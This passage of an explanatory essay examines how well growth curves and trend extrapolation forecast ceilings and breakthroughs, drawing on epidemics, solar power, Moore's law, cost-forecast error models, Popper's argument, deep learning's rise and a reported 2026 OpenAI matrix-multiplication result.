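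Knowing that growth has passed its inflection point doesn't tell a forecaster where it will level off either. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are the same up to an inflection point at 0.5 and then slow at different rates. Their damping terms imply ceilings from 0.67 to 1. The logistic rule that the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point would be right for only one of them.

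Early data can also fail to show when growth will slow if a population contains different groups. In another simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, an illness spreads through a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. They chose two sets of assumptions about each group's immunity and incubation period. The two resulting epidemics have the same number of cases for 18 days, then diverge sharply. Similarly, if the first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, early sales may be a poor guide to whether anyone else will buy it.

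The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who devised the logistic equation in the nineteenth century, used it to estimate a ceiling of 6.6 million for Belgium's population. He distrusted the result and two years later tried a different damping term, which matched the past equally well but gave a ceiling of 9.4 million. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up* points out that Belgium now has about 11 million people. In the twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others proposed a series of ceilings for world population. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* notes that the population passed each of them without pausing.

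### A curve can bend without levelling off

Even a visible slowdown may only be a change from fast to slower exponential growth. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines this possibility for the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain, using a model in which healthy people move into and out of confinement. Infections peak and decline if confinement is strict enough, but otherwise they keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. Growth slows in both cases, and at first the two curves look alike.

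Castro and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the Spanish lockdown. The model matched those data well, yet gave only a 26% chance that the measures in force would make infections peak. Its 95% range ran from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth. Infections did peak around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The forecast applied to the weaker measures before that, so the peak doesn't prove that 26% was too low.

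Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When the team generated complete, error-free data from the same model, fits to the growing phase still produced a wide range of possible futures. Even with real data from three weeks after the peak, the estimated end of the epidemic was uncertain by about three months.

### Inferring a ceiling from the process

If the growth data don't show where the ceiling is, a forecaster has to estimate it another way, usually from knowledge of what causes the growth and what will stop it. In an epidemic, for example, R₀ is the number of people one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. Once only a share S of the population remains susceptible, each case infects R₀ · S others. Active infections begin to fall when R₀ · S drops below 1, which happens once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease.

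Sandberg and colleagues offer this share as the ceiling, but it marks the peak of active infections. People who are ill at the peak go on infecting others while the epidemic declines. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, derive the final outcome from the standard equations, in which everyone mixes at random and recovery brings immunity. The share of people who escape infection altogether satisfies

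S = e^(R₀(S − 1))

The equation has no simple solution, but a computer finds one instantly.

| R₀ | Infected by the peak | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

Estimates of R₀ are rough early in an epidemic, when a forecast would be most useful. However, these errors have a fairly small effect on the predicted ceiling, which is the final share of people infected. Doubling R₀ from 1.5 to 3 raises that share by a factor of only 1.6. Fitting a curve to early data can produce far larger errors.

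The equation's assumptions can still mislead. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the first wave of Covid-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that did little to contain the virus. With an R₀ of 2.3, the model predicted that about 29% of the population would catch the disease after the peak, and antibody data suggested 30%. But the model also implies that 57% had been infected by the peak and 86% by the end, while their reading of the data gives 36% and 66%, so the predicted ceiling was 20 percentage points too high. The assumption of random mixing is a likely cause, because people with few contacts are less likely to be infected than the model implies.

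Reasoning from immunity worked better for Zika, a virus that mosquitoes spread. In July 2016, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and his colleagues forecast that the Latin American epidemic would end within three years, according to the college's *Zika epidemic likely to end within three years*. It subsided even faster than expected. But Ferguson told Science News, in *Zika epidemic peaking in Latin America* (2016), that the epidemic was already at its peak or very close to it, so the forecast didn't rely on early data alone. It's also uncertain whether immunity ended the epidemic, because researchers have documented enough immunity to stop the virus in only a few South American cities, according to *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data*.

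For many trends, nobody understands the process well enough to do even this. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) suggests that in such cases, including AI progress, we should by default expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, because someone who observes it at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. Under the usual version of this rule, a trend that is T years old has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more years. A ten-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting another ten years and a 17% chance of ending within two.

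This rule is a reasonable guard against assuming that growth must stop now, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. People examine trends when growth has become spectacular, which may be late in its life, rather than at random moments. The rule also ignores what continued growth would require. A quantity that has doubled every year for ten years must grow another thousandfold to last ten more, and the resources it depends on may run out before then.

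### How precisely must a forecaster know the ceiling?

A rough estimate of the ceiling can be good enough to forecast when growth will slow but useless for forecasting the final level. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the number of doubling times from a starting level y₀ to the inflection point is log₂(L/y₀ − 1), so a tenfold error in L moves that point by only about 3.3 doubling times. The same error changes the forecast of the final level tenfold, which is too large an error for a health ministry that wants to know how many people will fall ill.

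Forecasts of a breakthrough are usually about when a quantity will reach a certain level. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has to reach 100.

| Ceiling | Years needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 7.6 |
| 110 | 10.1 |
| 90 | never |

If the ceiling is at least twice the target of 100, logistic damping delays reaching the target by at most a year, and a ceiling of 1,000 gives almost the same date as one of 10,000. The delay grows quickly as the ceiling falls toward 100. With a ceiling of 90, the quantity never reaches 100, but after two years it is only 3% lower than it would be with a ceiling of 10,000.

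## How well have extrapolated technology trends predicted the future?

In his November 2004 MIT Technology Review column, *The Other Exponentials*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks extended two trends by the same method, overestimating progress in storage and underestimating it in DNA sequencing. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 gigabytes in 2004. If capacity kept doubling every year, Brooks calculated, a pocket device would hold 20 petabytes, or 20 million gigabytes, by 2024. The price of reading DNA had fallen from $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in 1990 to an expected one cent in 2005. If it kept falling at that rate, reading a person's 3.2 billion base pairs would cost $32,000 by 2020. Brooks later became a critic of this kind of reasoning.

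In 2024, the mainstream phones with the most storage held one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, puts the cost of sequencing a genome at about $500 in 2022. Continuing Brooks's rate for two more years gives about $12,700.

| | Storage in a pocket device | Reading a human genome |
|---|---|---|
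| Length of the past trend | 1 year | 15 years |
| Assumed pace | doubling every year | price halving every 18 months |
| Forecast | 20 million gigabytes in 2024 | $12,700 in 2022 |
| Outcome | 1,000 gigabytes | about $500 |
| Error | 20,000 times too much storage | 25 times too expensive |

The storage forecast was exactly right for three years. In 2007 Apple sold a 160-gigabyte iPod, three doublings from 20, but it never sold a larger one before dropping the model in 2014. These iPods contained a miniature hard disk, and the phones that replaced them used flash memory, which has no moving parts but cost far more per gigabyte. The first iPhone, also from 2007, held at most 8 gigabytes. Streaming then gave people less reason to carry their music and films. But weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because full-size hard disks also improved too slowly to match the forecast. The largest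 in 2024 held about 30 terabytes, so 20 petabytes would have filled more than 600 of them.

In DNA sequencing, laboratories switched to a different kind of machine. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that its figures up to October 2007 are for the older Sanger method, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 bases. Its figures from January 2008 are for machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once, most of them only 75 to 150 bases long. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so the institute assumes these machines cover the genome 30 times over, compared with six for Sanger. The cost of sequencing a genome still fell from about $3 million in January 2008 to about $750,000 in October.

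That one year accounts for only part of Brooks's error. His rate implied a cost of about $8 million at the start of 2008, so the actual cost was already well below his projection. After October 2008 the cost fell another 1,500-fold, about three times the reduction his rate implied. The old and new figures are also not fully comparable, because since 2008 the institute has assumed that a laboratory can match its fragments against an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling one from scratch.

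### Solar power and the slowdown that kept not coming

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly expected growth in solar power to level off. Its 2010 outlook projected that the world would reach 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024, but the world reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that yearly installations declined to 90 GW by 2035 in the main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook. Installations in 2025 were more than seven times that amount, according to *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) by the industry body SolarPower Europe.

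Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that most of the outlooks got total energy demand about right, but largely underestimated solar. Even the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, which assumes very ambitious policies, had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. Actual installations in 2025 came within 4% of that peak or passed it, depending on the estimate.

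The agency's defenders can say that these were scenarios rather than forecasts, and that the main one assumed governments would renew their existing policies and do little more. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey argues that this doesn't explain the flat curves. If policy had caused the past growth, continuing the same policy should have caused more of it. The scenarios also seem to leave out the effect of falling prices. Koomey estimates that the cost of solar panels has historically fallen 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had installed roughly 500 GW by the end of 2018. Another 20 years at a constant 100 GW a year would have multiplied that total by five and cut the price by 40 to 50%, which should have attracted more buyers.

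Commercial forecasters did not do much better. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Installations in 2024 were almost 600 GW. Battery prices also fell faster than forecasters expected. By 2020 they were around $175 per kilowatt-hour, while even the most optimistic projections from the 2010s had put them at about $250, according to pv magazine.

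Then growth did slow. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reported that yearly installations rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. On 30 November 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 to 556 GW, 15% below its count for 2025. In early 2025 it had expected 753 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Most analysts had guessed too low for nearly two decades, but by the time their forecasts caught up with the trend, growth was slowing and the forecasts were too high.

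The immediate cause was a change in Chinese policy. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) explains that in June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing new solar farms a fixed price and made them compete in auctions. In provinces that already had many solar panels, midday power had become nearly worthless, so developers postponed projects. This is damping, because each additional solar farm lowers the noon price for all of them. Yet a curve fitted to the installations of 2015 or 2020 could hardly have shown when this effect would start to matter, or when China would stop protecting developers from it.

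Forecasters now disagree about how long the slowdown will last. For 2030, the IEA expects 632 GW of new solar and BloombergNEF 658 GW, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). SolarPower Europe's June forecast is 864 GW. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer had expected the yearly market to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030, which now looks doubtful. Even with the slowdown, the IEA's 2018 scenario still looks far too low, since the reduced figure for 2026 is about six times the 90 GW that the scenario gave for 2035.

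### When a successor takes over, and when none comes

The genome forecast went wrong because a new method replaced an old one. Such replacements can keep a trend going far past the limits of any single technology. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limit and a better one replaced it.

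A German propeller aircraft set an air speed record of 755 km/h in 1939. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, so propeller aircraft could not go much faster. Jets took the record in 1945 and had raised it to 3,331 km/h by 1965. Over those 26 years, the record doubled about every 12 years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, it would have passed 40,000 km/h before 2010, which is fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. The record is still 3,530 km/h, set in 1976 by the SR-71, an American reconnaissance plane.

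The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew faster, reaching about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it doesn't count for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Nobody then wanted to pay for an aircraft that could take off by itself and fly that fast. The record stopped rising for economic reasons at least as much as for physical ones.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a forecaster assumes by extending such a curve. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling r times as high as the last and arrives T years after it. In the long run, the record grows by a factor of r every T years, whatever the shape of the individual S-curves:

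doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln r

If each generation of a technology triples the maximum speed and a new generation arrives every 15 years, the record speed doubles every 9.5 years. A forecaster who extends this trend is predicting that inventors will keep producing successors on schedule and that someone will keep buying them, but past speeds give almost no information about either.

### The layers under Moore's law

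Moore's law is the most famous success of extrapolation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components per chip over the previous six years and saw that it had doubled every year. He projected growth from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, and he was right. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and that pace lasted for decades, although the industry needed more and more researchers to sustain it. Chip companies also helped make the forecast come true by adopting it as a target.

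For a long time, fitting more components on a chip also gave computer users the speed they wanted. Engineers doubled the number of components by shrinking each one to about 71% of its former length and width, which halved its area. As transistors shrank, the power they used per unit of area stayed about the same, so engineers could also run them faster without overheating the chip. The clock speed of personal computers, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000. It doubled every 2.2 years, and at that rate would have reached about 1,000 gigahertz by 2020. Instead, heat held clock speeds to around 3.5 gigahertz from about 2002.

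Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. This kept total computing power growing, but only for work that software can divide among the cores. If a share p of a program has to run step by step, then n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10% of a program can't run in parallel, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Chipmakers also need growing sales to afford new factories, because the cost of a factory has doubled about every four years.

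In 2000, the transistor counts and clock speeds of the same chips both formed straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolating the transistor count would have produced a good forecast, but a forecast of clock speed made the same way would soon have been badly wrong.

### How fast forecast errors grow

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For many past dates, they used only the most recent six years of data available at the time to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

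Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size (its standard deviation) is K. A shock has a permanent effect. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20% one year, the model predicts that the usual decline will resume from the higher price, not that the price will return to the old trend line. The forecast for τ years ahead is therefore today's value plus τ times the estimated drift.

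There are two sources of error. The shocks of the next τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance, the square of the typical error. The drift is also only an estimate. With m yearly changes to estimate it from, its own variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

For short horizons, the first term dominates, and the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. Once the horizon is longer than the past record, the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

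The errors in the real data grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, set it to the value that best fitted the errors, and found that the model then described them well at nearly all horizons.

For storage, Brooks had a single yearly change and looked 20 years ahead, so the bracket in the formula is 20 + 400, or 420. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.32 for the cost of hard disks. If storage in pocket devices was about as erratic, the typical error of such a forecast is a factor of roughly 700, even without the correction for runs of good and bad years. Brooks's error, a factor of 20,000, was unlucky but not extraordinary. For the genome he had 15 years of data, but K for DNA sequencing is very high, at 0.83, so the typical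 error is still a factor of about 150. His forecast was off by a factor of 25, which is better than he could have expected.

Farmer and Lafond applied their model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. They had 33 yearly changes and estimated K at 0.15. Their formula gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range |
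|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The forecast range for solar panel prices in 2030 spans a factor of more than 50. Under this forecast, there is a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling for a third of a century.

Prices in 2026 provide a rough check on the forecast. Joule Post gives an average of €0.114 per watt for a common type of panel in Europe and a median of $0.385 in the United States, where prices had jumped before new import restrictions. Adjusted for exchange rates and about 40% inflation since 2013, these come to roughly 9 and 27 cents. The median forecast of 22 cents lies between them. A single outcome near the middle of such a wide range can't show that the range has the right width, but it is a respectable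 result for a method that uses no information about silicon, China or tariffs.

Dividing these errors by the trend's yearly change converts them into years. By 2030 the typical error is about 1.03 on the logarithmic scale, and the trend changes by 0.10 a year, so the error equals about ten years of progress. A price that the trend predicts for 2030 could easily arrive in 2020 or 2040.

Forecast dates are somewhat more accurate for technologies that improve faster, but the gain is limited because these technologies also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the size of the shocks, K, was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. If a technology's cost falls by about 40% a year (0.5 on the logarithmic scale) and the forecaster has 20 years of data, a cost level that the trend puts ten years away will typically arrive about four years early or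 late. With only five years of data, the typical error is nearly six years.

These figures may overstate how well trends predict progress. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960, without the full record, would not have known which ones to leave out. Also, 39 of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not significantly too high or too low. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

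### Does progress follow the calendar or production?

Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that progress depends on how many years have passed. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Koomey's 20 to 25% for solar panels is one such percentage. If x is everything produced so far, the cost is proportional to x^(−w), where w is larger for technologies whose costs fall faster as production grows. Wright's law seems more sensible than extrapolating over time, since manufacturers learn by making things.

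The two rules have been hard to tell apart in practice. Béla Nagy and colleagues tested them in 2013, on nearly the same data that Farmer and Lafond later used, and found that they performed about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the rules' errors directly and found that in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their forecasts are similar because, if production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt) and the cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is an exponential decline over time. The rules give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

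Solar power may now be such a case. World capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, so adding 556 GW in a year means growth of about 18%. At that pace, Wright's law with Koomey's percentages implies that panel prices will fall by 5 to 7% a year, compared with about 10% if the trend since 1980 continues. If capacity kept growing by 18% a year and Wright's law held, a price forecast for 2036 based on the trend since 1980 would be too low by roughly a third.

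## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

Gordon Moore correctly forecast ten years of growth in the number of components on a chip without knowing how engineers would achieve it. People who predict a breakthrough often go further and give a date for a specific discovery that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that no scientific method can support such a prediction.

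### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the view that social science can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. He called this view historicism. His preface condenses the case against it into five steps, which *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* sets out:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
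2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The first two steps are premises, and Popper infers the rest from them. Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper thought this was close to self-evident, because if knowledge grows, people will know things tomorrow that they can't already know today.

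The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a disc that turns on an axle and has thereby invented the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

Popper also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer calculating all of tomorrow's output would first have to go through all of tomorrow's steps, so it would finish too late for the answer to count as a prediction. He extended this claim to societies of people who predict one another.

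### Predicting that someone will find the answer

Critics, including Peter Urbach in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* (1978), object that a forecaster can predict that scientists will solve a problem, or how fast they will solve problems in general, without knowing any of the solutions. "The growth of knowledge" can mean what people will learn or how much they will learn, and the wheel example concerns only the first. Price forecast the size of scientific libraries without knowing what the new books would say. Similarly, a computer that can't calculate tomorrow's answer in advance may still be able to predict that it will be a whole number and arrive by noon.

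Sometimes even the date of a particular discovery is predictable. In 1990 nobody knew the sequence of the three billion letters in the human genome, but the Human Genome Project planned to have it by 2005 and finished in 2003. The researchers could estimate the remaining work because they knew the genome's length and already had a method for reading it, although they expected sequencing machines to improve.

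The wheel example also works only for ideas that a person acquires by hearing them described. Many discoveries consist of learning that an idea that has already been described is true. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. Mathematicians can state a conjecture decades before anyone proves it. Anyone can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question in advance. Popper could reply that a guess isn't a scientific prediction, and that someone with good enough grounds for the answer already has much of the knowledge.

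It also doesn't follow that history is unpredictable because knowledge is, since knowledge may influence history strongly without affecting everything in it. An actuary can forecast how many 70-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because those people are already alive and few conceivable discoveries would change the number much.

Mises Wire mentions another objection, that Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies rather than making unconditional predictions. Popper's answer, which applies equally to growth curves, was that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it do. Population growth that has continued for centuries can change within a decade. Moore's law, for example, depended on the chip industry hiring ever more researchers.

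A narrower version of Popper's argument holds. A forecaster can't predict the content of a new idea, or anything that depends on that content, such as what the idea will be useful for and which further problems it will raise. The forecaster can predict when a discovery will come only by estimating how much work remains, which is hard if the work depends on an idea nobody has had. The critics are right that the argument doesn't apply to rates and totals. But forecasting a rate requires assuming that future problems will resemble past ones, and logic can't guarantee that they will.

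### The missing parts in 2012

Deep learning is a harder case for forecasters than the wheel, because its main ideas were decades old by 2012, yet its success still surprised most of the field. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, until the network gives the right answers.

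Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the parts of deep learning accumulated. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's final layer, calculating how to change each parameter to improve the answer. It made networks of several layers practical to train. In the 1990s Yann LeCun used it to build networks that read handwritten digits, and at one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But the method worked badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other approaches.

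They changed their minds because of AlexNet, a network that Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered in an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its design differed little from that of a network LeCun described in 1998, but it was far larger, with 60 million parameters in eight layers compared with 60,000 in seven. Training it required much more computing power and far more examples than were available in the 1990s.

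The computing power came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia made for video games and that carry out many calculations at once. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use GPUs for other work. Demand was disappointing, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. But backpropagation divides easily into small calculations that can run at the same time, so two Nvidia cards let Hinton's team train their network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have.

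The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Li and a student calculated that hiring undergraduates to choose and label the images would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, cut this to two years. In 2009 Li could present ImageNet only as a conference poster, so she turned a smaller version into a yearly contest.

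The winners in 2010 and 2011 each barely improved on earlier results. Both used support vector machines, a rival method that many researchers then preferred. Li began to wonder whether the critics of her enormous dataset had been right. In 2012 AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points more than the previous winner.

Nothing in the contest results for 2010 and 2011 pointed to AlexNet. A large network and a large set of training images were each of little use without the other. When a result needs several parts together, progress on each may not show until the last one arrives. The date then depends on that last part, which may come from outside the field. Someone forecasting AlexNet in 2005 would have had to know about the plans of Nvidia, which sold graphics cards to gamers, and about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for piecework.

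Popper's argument explains only part of the surprise. A forecaster wouldn't have needed to invent a new kind of network, since LeCun's design was available to everyone. But people didn't know that this design would work well if they made it a thousand times larger. Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, but he had no way to tell when they would succeed. Anyone who shared his belief and predicted every year from 1986 that success would come the following year would have been wrong 25 times before being right.

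A reader of the article defended the sceptics by arguing that the components did not work separately, only in combination. This seems a fair judgement of the neural networks of 2008. But the sceptics made a poor forecast because they mistook the weakness of the available networks for a weakness of the whole approach. The opposite mistake is to assume that progress will continue at the pace of the 2012 jump.

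### A plateau that was not a limit

For decades, progress on matrix multiplication seemed to have almost reached its limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns gives a third with n² entries, and the school method needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight.

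Saving one multiplication matters because the four entries can themselves be matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using the trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Using it k times handles matrices of side n = 2^k with 7^k multiplications, which equals

n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807

Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can be multiplied with about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the school method. ω is the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. The table shows how the best known exponent fell. Its last column leaves out the constant factors of real algorithms, which can be enormous, so it isn't a guide to running times.

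| Date | Best known exponent | n to that power, for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 282 million |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 14.2 million |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 13.7 million |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.9 million |
| Limit that most experts expected | 2 | 1.0 million |

Between 1990 and 2024, the exponent fell by about 0.005. At that pace, reaching 2.25 would have taken about another 800 years. An internal OpenAI model reached it in one step in October 2026. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*, compared the result to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which beat the world record by 55 centimetres.

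A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the matrix multiplication records from 1990 to 2024 would have put the limit near 2.37. But the curve had flattened because researchers were still refining the same method. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described a new record as the end of the line for the method researchers had relied on for decades.

Despite the plateau, most experts expected the exponent to fall to 2 eventually, IFLScience reported. It can't go lower, because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the answer. Nobody knew of an obstacle above 2, but that was only weak evidence that none existed. According to Quanta Magazine, opinions on the question were based on a sense of how the world should be.

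They were wrong too. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The October result had already shown that algorithms can get as close to this exponent as anyone likes, so the new part is a lower bound. As *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains, any arithmetic procedure that multiplies two n-by-n matrices exactly needs at least

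n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions cost nothing. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, has confirmed this for procedures without division.

The proof starts from a different task, checking several separate lists for repeated items. The model showed that an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress the circuits for this task below the minimum size the task requires. That is a contradiction, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4.

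For seven weeks, the best known exponent, 2.25, was also the best possible one, but nobody knew it. The history of records gave no sign that progress had ended. A long plateau had been followed by an enormous improvement, which turned out to be the last one possible. Finding the limit required a proof. According to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Scott Aaronson, a researcher in computational complexity, was less surprised by the value of 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

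The same paper shows how hard it is to foresee what a solution will contain. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of the paper's intermediate steps answers a question open since the early 1970s. The step implies that in circuits that check a list for duplicates, the number of logic gates must grow faster than the length of the list. For comparable problems, researchers had previously proved only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the input. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance. Someone who had forecast a solution to the matrix problem by 2026 would still have had no reason to expect progress on circuits.

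### Measuring a success rate

The October result on matrices came from a much larger experiment, which is close to what Popper's critics had in mind. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that most results came from a single prompt instructing the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

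Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. Suppose someone now draws new problems of the same kind and difficulty, and suppose the model's successes are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success among m problems is then

1 − (1 − 0.093)^m

| New problems | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 62% |
| 30 | 2.8 | 95% |
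| 100 | 9.3 | more than 99.9% |

With a hundred problems, a forecaster can be almost certain that the model will solve at least one, and can expect it to solve between about 4 and 15. The model is still much more likely to fail than succeed on any particular problem. The forecaster needs only this formula to make the prediction, and learns nothing about the proofs from it.

The 9.3% is only a rough figure, though. It counts partial progress as success, which overstates how often the model solves problems. But it may also leave out some problems the model solved, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Successes and failures are also not fully independent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one that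 the other two depended on. The real spread around the expected number is therefore probably wider than the formula implies.

The choice of problems matters even more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the rate applies to. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the rate covers both famous open problems and questions that no mathematician had asked.

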